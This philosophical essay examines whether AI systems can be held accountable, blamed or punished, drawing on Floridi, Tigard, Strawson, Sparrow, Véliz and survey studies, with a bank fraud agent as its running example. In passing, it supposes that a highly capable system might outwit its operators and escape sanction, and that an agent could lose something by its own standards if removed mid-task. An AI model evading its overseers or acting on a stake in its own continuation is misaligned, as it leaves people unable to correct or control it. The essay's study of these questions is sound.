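Floridi and Sanders (2004) prepared the way for this argument in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* by separating moral agency from responsibility. They count any agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To be an agent, a system must be interactive (it and its environment can act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). It doesn't need free will or mental states.

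Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer considers. One of their examples is a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, containing beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by picking a bead at random. If the machine loses, he removes the beads for the moves it made. If the game is a draw, he replaces each of them with two, and if the machine wins, with four. After enough games it stops losing. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the machine's play change, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. If the observer also watches the beads, the machine is only following a fixed rule for adding and removing them, so at that level it is not an agent.

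Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally accountable for an outcome if the outcome is morally good or bad and the agent is its source. Responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and killed him anyway, so he was accountable without being responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can likewise be the source of something good even though the dog is only playing a game.

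They also consider how to censure artificial agents that cause evil. People censure one another with mild disapproval, isolation and, at the extreme, execution. The equivalents for an artificial agent are monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting it without a backup. They point out that anti-virus software already treats infected files in much this way.

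The bank's restrictions fit this list fairly well, but that doesn't settle the question. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, the agent was accountable for the customer's trouble as soon as it froze her account, and would have remained so if the bank had done nothing, so the restrictions didn't make it accountable. They also deny that re-engineering an artificial agent punishes it, any more than building higher banks punishes a river. Their argument shows that we can evaluate a machine morally and repair it without asking whether it is to blame, but not that the repair holds the machine to account in the procedural sense.

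The bank's agent may also not be an agent by their criteria. A customer who followed it for several months would see wrongful freezes become rarer and might conclude that it had adapted, but an engineer would see that a manager had set the threshold to 0.95 in a settings file. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf make a similar objection in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, which distinguishes the user's view of a system from the designer's. From the designer's view, they argue, a system that runs on a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This is a difficulty for the idea of censure, because the people who can modify or delete a system usually have the designer's view of it. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, proposes treating artefacts as moral factors instead of moral agents, which seems a better description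 of a fraud score with a threshold.

### Holding first, being second

Tigard makes the stronger claim that people can hold machines responsible as well as trace harm to them. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* relies on a contrast between two views. On one view, responsibility is a property. The facts about the clerk make him responsible or not, and our reactions ought to follow those facts. On the other, responsibility is a process in which people hold one another responsible, and being responsible depends on those practices. Tigard writes that "holding is conceptually prior to being responsible", a claim that Champagne attacks directly in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*.

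If responsibility is a property, machines don't have it, or at least not the human kind. Tigard accepts that only fully functioning adult human beings have moral agency in the natural sense. The process view leaves more room for holding machines responsible, because people can adapt their practices to new members of a community.

Tigard then justifies punishment by its results. We fine companies, for example, although a company can hardly show the response we hope for from a human wrongdoer. Tigard rejects Robert Sparrow's claim that punishment requires a target capable of suffering, which would mean that results are not enough. If results are enough, AI systems are suitable targets. People can narrow the domain in which a system works, withdraw behaviours they had authorised, or rewrite its code, and the system may then behave better. Tigard concludes that we can hold the system to account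 in this way.

In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) heavily qualifies his conclusion that we can hold a machine accountable. He was looking for "general mechanisms for holding diverse objects responsible", and he borrows Shoemaker's scheme even though Shoemaker studied human beings. He adds that AI systems are not similar enough to us in kind to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He therefore does not mean that the customer's anger at the machine would be fitting in Shoemaker's sense.

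He also concedes that these sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed people in general intelligence. We usually expect more of people who understand more, and we hold adults to account for things we overlook in children. If accountability is successful adjustment, though, a thermostat is highly accountable, while a system that could follow an argument about rent and outwit its operators might hardly be accountable at all.

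Tigard could reply that power matters in human cases as well, since a dictator whom no court can reach is not accountable, however well he understands the charges. That seems right, but it only shows that accountability requires some power over the actor. It doesn't show that power is enough, because we have all the power we need over a thermostat and still can't hold it accountable.

### Blame as training

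Some philosophers have long explained human responsibility by its effects. In 1961, J. J. C. Smart compared two schoolboys who neglect their homework, one because he is lazy and the other because he is stupid. Threats and promises can influence the lazy boy but not the stupid one, so there is some point in holding the lazy boy responsible. On the simplest *moral-influence theory*, being responsible just means being open to this sort of influence.

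Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer have developed more careful versions of this view, in which blame improves conduct by making people more sensitive to reasons. Vargas thinks praise and blame are justified because, over time, they make us better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. McGeer thinks other people's expectations support this ability. For example, a clerk who knows his colleagues will object if he ignores customers' troubles begins to notice those troubles.

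*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that blame changes people's behaviour because it is unpleasant. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The resentment gives the man a reason to apologise, but breaking the promise was already wrong. According to Gogoshin, resentment only adds an unpleasant consequence to the moral reason he already had. We can't see other people's reasons, and we approve even of those who do the right thing only to impress us, so Gogoshin writes that in this respect "we are programming one another".

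If our practices of blame require only reliable conduct, a robot could meet the standard. Gogoshin argues that robots able to follow moral norms reliably, if they can be built, would be morally responsible and would belong to the moral community. They would still lack moral autonomy, which means acting on the moral reason itself. Gogoshin regards this autonomy as a higher level of agency, which those practices neither require nor reliably produce.

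The argument is useful against anyone who compares machines with an idealised human being, but it is less convincing about accountability. Gogoshin acknowledges that we ask people for their reasons after they have done wrong, but says that their answers are unreliable and affect the punishment more than the initial blame. The bank's restrictions are supposed to resemble a disciplinary hearing, which takes place only after someone may have done wrong, when reasons count most.

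Gogoshin's view also doesn't imply that restricting a robot holds it responsible. On this view, a robot is responsible if it can reliably comply with norms, and adults who consistently break moral norms lack that ability. An agent that keeps freezing the wrong accounts would therefore not be responsible. Retraining might make it responsible for future freezes, but wouldn't hold it responsible for those it has already made. The view also seems to excuse a clerk who freezes accounts out of spite every week, though most of us would blame that clerk more than one who did it once.

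Gogoshin is cautious about blaming robots. Even if a robot caused a mass killing, it is far from certain that we would see a purpose in blaming or punishing it, and where possible we would hold the people behind it responsible. Gogoshin relies on Smith's distinction between being culpable and being an appropriate target of active blame. A robot might therefore be responsible even if it was never appropriate to actively blame it.

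### Spam filters, trained dogs and the measure of improvement

If improving later behaviour is enough for accountability, people hold many things to account. Suppose a spam filter misfiles 14 of a user's 1,000 messages one week. She marks each mistake, the filter updates, and the next week it misfiles six. By this standard, she has held the filter to account, and Michie's operator did the same to a set of matchboxes by removing beads from them.

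Floridi and Sanders can accept the spam filter as a moral agent. They treat morality as a numerical threshold. A filter is good if the share of messages it misfiles stays within a tolerance people have chosen, and bad if it doesn't. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, this filter was bad in the first week and good in the second. This isn't absurd, since they don't blame the filter, but it is harder to accept that the user has held the filter responsible.

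A defender of Tigard's view could still accept it, arguing that artificial responsibility comes in degrees and that a spam filter has very little. This position is consistent, but it makes the claim about the bank much less interesting. "The bank held its agent to account" would mean only that the bank adjusted the agent after an error and the adjustment worked. A customer who heard the claim over the phone would reasonably expect it to mean more.

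It is also unclear what counts as improvement. In the earlier example of 200 accounts, honest customers made up 9 per cent of the agent's freezes at a threshold of 0.80 and 3 per cent at 0.95. If the bank tolerates 5 per cent, raising the threshold brought the agent within the limit. But the share of frauds that it failed to stop rose from zero to about 47 per cent, so by that measure it got much worse. The bank has to decide which measure matters, and the agent has no say in that decision. The clerk could argue at his hearing that he had frozen honest customers' accounts because the bank had told him to stop as many frauds as possible.

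A dog is a harder case, because disapproval itself can change what it does. If a dog takes food from the table and its owner says "no" sharply, it may stop without any other intervention. Gogoshin's description of blame as a sting that trains behaviour fits the dog well. A good guide dog also reliably does what people expect of it in its role. If sensitivity to disapproval and reliable conduct are enough for moral responsibility, it is hard to see why the dog isn't morally responsible.

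Most people would deny that improving later behaviour is enough for accountability. Floridi and Sanders accept that dogs are moral agents but not that they are responsible. Champagne endorses the view that a well-trained animal never becomes responsible, but an obedient child does once she starts to exercise her own judgment. Her behaviour may not improve when this happens, and it may well get worse.

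### Adjusting a system and getting it to respond

We could exclude the spam filter by requiring the target to improve by responding to a norm, not just by being adjusted. Suppose the bank secretly drugs the clerk's coffee to make him more cautious, and his wrongful freezes fall by half. At another branch, a manager tells a clerk about the customer's rent, the clerk sees that he should have rung her, and his wrongful freezes also fall by half. Both clerks have improved equally, but nobody has held the drugged clerk to account.

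Vargas and McGeer can explain the difference, because the drug bypasses the capacity that blame is meant to develop. By the same reasoning, raising a threshold bypasses whatever capacity a system has to respond to criticism. Retraining is a less clear case. It could give a system a capacity it lacked, much as schooling does, but engineers can retrain a system without it understanding any criticism.

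A system that responded to a norm would change its conduct when criticised, without anyone altering its parameters or settings. The change would also depend on what the critic said, as in the earlier test with the customer's rent and the first letter of her name. If the bank later showed that the criticism was mistaken, the system would undo the change.

The spam filter changes after a correction, but an accidental click affects it just as much as a justified complaint. The dog does better, although it may learn only to leave the food alone while its owner is in the room. Language models are the most promising of these. Most of the models in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiments obeyed the rule whenever the instructions stated it as a command, without being retrained. This is not adjustment in the same sense as changing 0.80 to 0.95.

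Champagne warns against reading too much into such behaviour. Iron reliably responds to a wet environment by rusting, but it does not think of its environment as wet. He thinks a robot's behaviour is similar, even if the robot can report its goal, because reporting a goal doesn't show that the robot knows why it is pursuing it.

The comparison with rusting iron is a good reply to the view that reliable reactions are enough. It is less persuasive against a system that could tell good criticisms from bad ones in unfamiliar cases. Iron can't do this, and people's ability to do it is much of our evidence that they respond to reasons. Champagne would still say that the system lacked the mental states that blame requires, which may be true, but the comparison with iron doesn't show it.

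Responsiveness therefore separates the clerk from the spam filter, with dogs and language models somewhere in between. But it doesn't support the claim that the bank's restrictions were a form of accountability. The forward-looking view was attractive because only results mattered, and now it depends on how the results came about. Raising the threshold worked as the drug did, without the agent registering any criticism. A restriction could still pass the test if operators told a system why they were restricting it and that explanation changed its conduct. The improvement would then come from the criticism, and the restriction might be unnecessary.

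This also weakens Tigard's comparison with companies. A fined company employs people who can read the judgment, dispute it and change how the company works. Gogoshin reports Christian List's proposal that a company can be morally responsible if it can make normative judgments about its choices and respond to them, get the information it needs for those judgments, and control what it does. Compliance departments and ethics committees can make the judgments. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the same conditions, and considers it an empirical question whether any does. But a company that meets these conditions is a precedent for holding responsive AI systems to account, and the bank's fraud agent isn't a responsive system.

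### Why useful treatment is not yet blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are generally morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make it appropriate to blame or praise them. Whether a response to someone's actions is appropriate is a separate question from whether it is useful. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace developed an objection along these lines to explaining punishment by its consequences in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). According to *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, he argued that this approach leaves some of our attitudes unexplained and may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else.

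The difficulty about wrongdoers is easy to see with software. Suppose the bank runs ten copies of a fraud agent, one for each region. The northern copy wrongly freezes an account, so the bank retrains all ten, and each then makes fewer errors. If corrective treatment that improves conduct counts as accountability, the bank has held nine agents accountable for a freeze they had no part in. With people, we distinguish correction from accountability. After one clerk's mistake, the bank might send the whole staff on a course, but it would discipline only that clerk.

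The difficulty about attitudes arises even when nobody does anything to the wrongdoer. The customer may resent a spiteful clerk for years without ever telling him, so her resentment isn't a failed attempt to improve him. She can also want the bank to retrain its agent without resenting the agent.

A supporter of the forward-looking view can reply that good effects justify the practice as a whole, not each act within it. On Vargas's theory, we have a practice of blaming wrongdoers because societies with one do better, but within the practice we blame people for what they did. This answers the case of the nine innocent agents, because the practice blames only wrongdoers, and it allows for resentment that does nobody any good. It also explains why a court has held a burglar to account even if he burgles another house after his release.

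The reply is a good defence of having such a practice, but under it, improvement is no longer the test of whether a particular act belongs to the practice. The burglar's sentence counts because a court found him guilty and sentenced him for what he had done, regardless of how he behaved afterwards. Similarly, the bank's new threshold would count as holding the agent accountable only if somebody had judged the agent to be at fault and chosen the restriction in response. The bank that raised its threshold after reading a court ruling did not hold anything accountable, even if it never froze another honest customer's account.

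Tigard grants that some people, including Wallace, will find a consequence-based account unsatisfying, but replies that he is looking only for mechanisms general enough to cover very different kinds of thing. That fairly describes a more modest project. But if the mechanisms give us no way to distinguish a wrongdoer from a bystander, they leave out much of what we want from accountability, for people and machines alike.

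### Whether people want the target to be responsible

Champagne objects to the process view itself, arguing that being held responsible doesn't make anyone responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials arrest as a spy. They ask him where a secret briefcase is, and he truthfully answers that he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television reports the story, and more than a billion people blame him, but their blame can't make him know where the briefcase is. Champagne argues that a robot likewise lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, however many people blame it and however human its answers sound.

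The example refutes the idea that anyone becomes responsible once enough people blame him, but a defender of the process view needn't hold that idea. One standard of the practice of blaming spies is that the accused must have spied, and the officials violated it. The question for machines is whether our practices also require the target to have certain mental states. Champagne thinks they do, and says that people want those they blame to really be in the wrong.

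Champagne's evidence for this is mixed. He cites a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years before officials discovered she was an impostor. The hospital dismissed her, and Champagne takes the reaction to show that people care whether someone is a real nurse even if nobody can point to incompetence. But what makes someone a real nurse is largely that an institution has trained and licensed her. The case shows that a person can lack a status she appears to have, but that status still comes from an institutional practice. The president of the province's nursing order also raised a practical concern, that the woman's actions could have had serious consequences for patients.

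Champagne also observes that *Star Trek* devoted an episode to whether the android Data deserves praise or blame, while nobody needed to ask this about Worf, an alien. He infers that our intuitions favour beings made of flesh. He may be right, in which case many people will resist blaming machines. But intuitions can be mistaken, and by Champagne's own standard, whether an android is responsible does not depend on what viewers think.

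Tigard replies that the two views were never meant to be mutually exclusive, and that most theorists probably combine them. He notes that Champagne himself says a person is guilty once a jury finds them guilty, which sounds more like the process view than the property view. (Champagne does add "and thus was", so he presumably means that a jury following a proper method discovers guilt that already existed.) Champagne also predicts that people won't give up the property view because they have held it for so long. Tigard responds by citing the enormous influence of P. F. Strawson, who built his account of responsibility around our attitudes to one another. Tigard concludes that moral responsibility lies primarily in the natural moral community, even if that community now contains artificial agents.

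Champagne and Tigard disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither believes that today's AI systems have the responsibility of an adult human, but they disagree about whether people can properly be said to hold something responsible without it. Champagne compares artificial responsibility to fool's gold, which differs from gold whatever we call it. The comparison is a little unfair to Tigard, who put the word "artificial" in his title and explained what he meant by it. It would be a fairer criticism of a bank that only changed a value from 0.80 to 0.95 and then wrote to its customer that it had held the agent accountable.

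## Whether the system must understand or suffer the consequence

The agent probably experienced nothing when it lost its permissions, whereas the clerk would have known that his managers thought badly of him and would have minded. Several philosophers think this difference separates holding someone to account from maintaining equipment, although they disagree about which part of it matters.

### Resenting someone and managing him

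In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson starts from how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Likewise, the customer's rent goes unpaid whether the clerk misread a figure or acted out of spite. Strawson thinks reactions such as resentment and gratitude reflect people's demand for some degree of goodwill from one another.

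Some excuses leave that demand for goodwill in place. If the clerk says that he didn't know about the rent, or that his manager forced him to freeze the account, he is asking the customer not to resent this freeze, but she can still expect goodwill from him. Other excuses concern the person instead of the act. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and "His mind has been systematically perverted", which give us reason to stop demanding goodwill from him, at least for now.

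We then tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. We may pity or fear him, but we can't resent or forgive him. Strawson says we can fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. He contrasts this with the *participant attitude* of people who are involved with one another. We can also take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults, to make policy or to escape the strains of involvement, but Strawson doubts that we can keep it up for long.

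Restricting the bank's agent looks like a plainer case of the objective attitude than any Strawson describes. He was writing about attitudes to human beings, where objectivity usually displaces another reaction. A nurse who stays calm when a confused patient insults her, for example, is holding back the anger she would feel towards anyone else, while the manager who changes 0.80 to 0.95 isn't holding back any reaction.

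It doesn't follow that every restriction on an AI system expresses this attitude. On Strawson's account, people who punish an offender withdraw some of their goodwill from him because they still see him as a member of the moral community who has ignored its demands. A driving ban can express that view of the drunk driver, while the same ban on the woman who had a seizure expresses only concern about her driving. So a restriction on an AI system could express the participant attitude if we could sensibly demand goodwill from the system.

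Strawson's contrast also allows for blaming people to influence them. He accepts that blame and punishment improve conduct, and objects only to forgetting that they express our attitudes as well. A manager can reprimand the clerk to improve him and still mean the reprimand. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson's position as "avowedly consequentialist", alongside his appeals to human nature and everyday practice.

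Young children are an intermediate case. Strawson says that parents can't take either attitude to them purely, because a child is only gradually becoming someone who can resent and be resented. He writes that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". Parents rehearse blame with a child because they expect her to grow into someone who understands it. Language models also respond to some criticism, and a bank could explain each restriction to its agent and return permissions as the agent's record improved. But an agent that earned them back would have shown that it was reliable, and a machine can be reliable without understanding blame.

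### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in what would normally be a war crime. The candidates include its designers or programmers, the commanding officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself. Sparrow argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for what it does. He also rules out the weapon, because we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.

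Sparrow argues that if engineers built a robot that could suffer, it would deserve as much protection as the soldiers it replaced, which would defeat the moral purpose of sending robots to war.

Tigard replies with the example of a psychopath in prison who isn't sorry and may never improve. We would still say the state has punished him. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks punishment requires remorse, but Sparrow requires only suffering, and a psychopath may hate being locked up as much as anyone.

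A better counterexample would be a homeless man who breaks a shop window in November because he wants to spend the winter in a warm cell. The court convicts him and sends him to prison until March, and he is delighted. It seems natural to say that the court held him to account but that the punishment didn't have its intended effect. If so, a sanction doesn't have to hurt the person who receives it.

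But the court chose prison because nearly everyone dislikes it, and a magistrate who knew what the man wanted might have chosen something else. The bank has no such choice with its fraud agent, because a stricter threshold, a suspension and deletion burden the bank to very different degrees, but none is worse than another for the agent. So Sparrow seems to be right that a sanction must at least be of a kind that can burden the kind of actor that receives it.

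Whether the actor must feel the burden is less clear. A planning agent with a lasting goal could lose something by its own standards if its operators removed it halfway through a task, whether or not it felt anything. We also call a fine a burden on a company without supposing that the company feels pain. Sparrow's condition would be easier to defend if it required an actor with something to lose. A being that can suffer is the most familiar example of such an actor.

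### Shame, and the judgment behind the penalty

Kenneth Himma asks whether the target can be conscious of anything, including the judgment against it. He holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to tell right from wrong. The second ability includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts bring a rule into play, and applying the rule in obvious cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder prohibits setting fire to someone. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all these conditions implicitly require consciousness. He adds that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience conscious states such as pride and shame.

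Language models make the first of these claims harder to assess. They can apply a rule against murder to a written description of someone setting fire to a person, and they at least appear to identify which facts matter. They may only be imitating the abilities on Himma's list, but anyone who argues this has to say what the imitation lacks. If what it lacks is consciousness, the list no longer gives us an independent reason to think consciousness is necessary.

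The claim about shame fits the clerk well. When he is told at the hearing that he was careless, he may feel ashamed before anyone mentions a penalty, and he may care less about the penalty than about what his colleagues now think. The psychopath is a more serious problem for this view than for Sparrow's. He can suffer in his cell, but he may feel no shame about why he is there, and it still seems rational to punish him. Himma could reply that the psychopath is at least conscious and capable of pride. But that makes the condition quite weak, and if a conscious person can be indifferent to censure, it is no longer obvious why consciousness should matter to it.

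The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that machines could have something that serves the same function as guilt. It describes human guilt as, at least in part, a mechanism for correcting errors. When other people criticize us, we feel guilt, which leads us to change how we represent the situations in which we chose wrongly. The article argues that robots will need this kind of "machine guilt" to be useful in society.

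This is a plausible account of part of what guilt is for, but guilt involves more than correcting a mistake. A guilty clerk corrects his view of sudden transfers, but he also thinks about the customer, wants to apologise, and may accept a reprimand as deserved. Strawson places an offender's readiness to accept punishment in the same range of attitudes as other people's indignation. If machine guilt consists only of the correction, a reprimand has no further purpose once the system has updated itself. The clerk might still feel that he owed the customer an apology years after he stopped making the mistake.

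### Knowing what it is like to be hurt

Philosophers of mind use *zombie* for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) applies the idea to ethics in *Moral zombies*. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise as people do, without feeling empathy or remorse. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that today's algorithms act like moral zombies in some ways, though they resemble people in far fewer ways than a moral zombie would.

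Véliz's main reason is that moral understanding depends on experience. Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given. People need some experience of pain and pleasure to imagine kinds they haven't felt, as when someone who has never given birth sympathises with a woman in labour. A system with no such experience could have values only as items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

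That description fits the bank's agent. The bank counted the customer's weekend without money as a cost of $4,000, and later $19,000. The agent could use either figure without knowing what it is like to be unable to pay the rent.

A functionalist would object that a system which reliably acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz first replies that we may never build such a system, because rules are only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. If the programmer added an exception for vaccination, the machine would fail in the next unforeseen case. This is a good argument against systems that follow short lists of rules, but it is weaker against language models, which learn from a vast number of examples and can usually recognise that vaccinating a child is justified even if the child cries.

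Her other reply is that treating algorithms as moral agents would excuse the people responsible for them and encourage those people to be reckless. That is an excellent reason not to announce that the agent is to blame, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since a true statement can have bad effects.

The argument from experience doesn't depend on either reply. If it succeeds, Véliz is right that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", and telling the customer that the bank had punished its agent would be too. She concludes that algorithms are not accountable, but by that she means they lack a kind of moral responsibility that involves being open to blame. A forum could, in principle, question a system that felt nothing, reject its explanation and reduce its authority. The system would then be accountable in the procedural sense without being blameworthy. This would be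 stranger than the clerk's hearing, where everyone assumes that he knows why the customer is upset.

### Design as manipulation

Another argument implies that we should excuse even a machine that could suffer, feel shame and understand pain. Suppose a hypnotist secretly convinces the clerk overnight that anyone who moves money before paying a landlord is a thief. The next morning, the clerk freezes the customer's account. Nobody forces him, and he believes he is acting on his own convictions, but we would excuse him because the hypnotist put them there. The philosopher Robert Kane called this *covert nonconstraining control*, because the controller gets the victim to want what the controller wants, instead of blocking his choices.

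Hypnotizing a clerk is different from limiting his options. If a manager allows the clerk only to freeze an account or leave it alone, the clerk can still freeze it out of spite and be to blame. A hypnotist interferes with how the clerk decides, as well as with what he can do.

The argument is that designers do the same to machines, giving them aims and a way of weighing options so that they reliably do what they were built for. If the hypnotist's influence excuses the clerk, the designers' influence should excuse the machine for everything it does. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* reaches a similar conclusion using Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history. On this view, even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would have the wrong history to be responsible, because it was engineered.

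Adding randomness to the machine's choices wouldn't help, since the designers would have decided how to use the random numbers. Letting the machine rewrite its own aims might not help either, because it would judge the new aims by standards that came from the designers. But the same could be said of a child who revises her parents' values using the judgment they taught her. If the excuse doesn't apply to her, that is because her parents never had the hypnotist's degree of control over her, and because she meets people and situations they didn't plan for. For the same reasons, it presumably wouldn't apply to a machine with loose enough instructions and a varied enough history.

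The way developers train current systems also weakens the comparison with hypnosis. A manipulator arranges a result they want, but nobody chose the very different thresholds at which GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano passed cases to a person. A model with aims its developers didn't intend is more like someone with a peculiar upbringing than someone under hypnosis, and Watson thought that an upbringing might reduce blame without always removing it. The manipulation argument works best for simple systems such as the fraud agent, whose aim the bank chose, but hardly anyone wanted to blame those systems anyway.

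If the argument succeeds, it counts against resentment but not against restrictions. People take the objective attitude in response to pleas such as "His mind has been systematically perverted", but they may need to watch the hypnotised clerk more closely than a spiteful one.

### What a company's members add

Companies seem to be counterexamples to all of these arguments. People and courts hold companies responsible even though companies have no feelings, have never been ashamed, and were designed by their founders for a purpose. Christian List's conditions for a responsible company concern its judgments, information and control, and don't require the company itself to be conscious.

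The usual rejoinder is that a company has human members. They answer each argument in a different way:

- The owners lose money when a court fines the company, so somebody feels the penalty.
- Its directors can be ashamed of what the court says about it.
- Its employees know what it is like to be hurt, and can object to a policy on that ground.
- Its board can rewrite the founders' rules, because the members' own values didn't come from those rules.

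A machine has engineers and users, but they aren't part of it and don't make its decisions the way directors make a board's.

This rejoinder is convincing, though it doesn't require the members to be guilty. Suppose a court fines a bank for something it did 15 years ago, and everyone involved has since left. The current directors did nothing wrong, but they can still understand the judgment and respond to it on the bank's behalf.

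Suppose the bank replaces its staff one by one with AI agents until no humans remain. A court could still seize its money to compensate customers. If the agents could also understand the judgment, contest it and change the bank's policies in response, List's conditions might still hold, and the proceedings would look much as they do today. But if a customer were indignant at the bank, no one there could care. The comparison with companies therefore better supports the claim that a system without feelings can be accountable than the claim that it can be blameworthy.

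*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that if a robot can't be a moral agent on its own, it can't be partly responsible as a member of a group either. On this view, the agent doesn't gain a share of responsibility by being grouped with the employee, who has the understanding it lacks. Many of the bank's members understand the customer's complaint, which makes it appropriate to hold the bank accountable, but not its software.

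### What people demand

Véliz writes that when an algorithm wrongs us, it wouldn't occur to us to punish it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) tested this sort of claim in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They gave each of 3,315 people in the United States a story about a harmful act in medicine or war. In each story, an AI program, a robot or a human committed the act, either fully autonomously or under human supervision. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how much punishment it deserved and how aware it was of what it had done.

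Participants whose story involved a machine also rated whether punishing machines in general would deter or reform them, or satisfy the wish for retribution. They then rated whether they would allow machines to own assets and have some physical independence. Lima and colleagues regard assets as a precondition for civil liability, because a machine without them cannot compensate a victim, and physical independence as a precondition for criminal punishment.

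| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (0 to 3) | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment deserved (0 to 3) | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act (0 to 3) | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Punishment would deter it (−2 to 2) | −0.75 | Not asked |
| Punishment would satisfy retribution (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | Not asked |
| It could learn from its wrongful act (−2 to 2) | 0.55 | Not asked |
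| It should be able to hold assets (−2 to 2) | −0.96 | Not asked |
| It should have physical independence (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | Not asked |

On average, participants rated machines about 59 per cent as high as humans for punishment, but only about 28 per cent as high for awareness. They thought autonomous agents slightly more responsible and slightly more deserving of punishment than supervised ones. In answering general questions before they read the story, many participants said that punishing a machine would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution, but they chose to punish one about a minute later.

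Lima and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that people may punish machines mainly to reform them. Participants tended to punish machines more if they thought punishment would deter them (a correlation of 0.34) or satisfy retribution (0.28), but believing that it would reform them was unrelated to how much they punished (−0.02). If participants had thought of punishment mainly as correction, those who believed that machines could learn should have favored it more.

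The results don't necessarily show that people contradict themselves. Someone may want to punish a machine to warn its makers, or to declare that the act was wrong, without expecting the machine to care. Lima and colleagues mention that punishing an AI system could teach people that an action is wrong. The ratings also don't show what participants imagined the punishment to be. Some may have been thinking of shutdown, so they might readily say that the bank punished its agent. And the averages hide a lot of disagreement, since many participants gave the machines no punishment at all.

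*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) added companies to the comparison. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who managed potato fields and used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. In some versions, a dry season left many people seriously ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

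What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, and they judged the robot's action about as wrong as anyone else's. They were as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as to say that the employee did. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, participants didn't prefer it for the robot. These answers seem to conflict with the low awareness ratings in the other survey, but here the story stated what Jarvis knew. It also gave the robot a man's name and the pronoun "his", which may have encouraged participants to think of it as a person.

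When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Oddly, those who read that the robot had knowingly polluted the water blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*. Their favoured explanation is that real harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, whereas they can blame a robot freely when little is at stake. The effect needs replication, since it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

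Both surveys also predate the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most respondents had probably never had a long conversation with a machine, and the answers could be quite different now.

### The retribution gap

In 2016 John Danaher predicted a similar problem. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. If a machine caused the harm and no person was at fault, they won't find one, because a machine lacks the culpability that retribution requires. Danaher called this mismatch the *retribution gap*. Compensation doesn't close it. Even if the bank refunded the customer's late fee and paid her something for the weekend, she might still want to find someone who deserves punishment.

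Lima and colleagues think their results agree with Danaher, and the results do show that many people want to punish machines but doubt that doing so would satisfy them. But the inverse outcome effect suggests that people may focus less on the machine when the harm is serious. Participants in the larger survey also assigned responsibility and punishment to the people and organisations around the machine, such as its manufacturer. So the gap may often close once there is a suitable person to blame. Lima and colleagues leave open whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish its machine.

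They also report two criticisms of Danaher. Kraaijeveld argues that people can learn to control their retributive impulses. Sætra argues that a conflict between those impulses and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions. Neither survey measured whether the conflict has that effect.

A shutdown could make the problem worse if the bank presented it as justice. Danaher worried that the gap would encourage scapegoating, and an AI system is a convenient scapegoat because it has no family, it won't appeal, and the bank may have been planning to replace it anyway. If the customer accepts the shutdown as deserved punishment, she may never ask who decided that freezes needed no phone call.

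### If shutdown could harm a system

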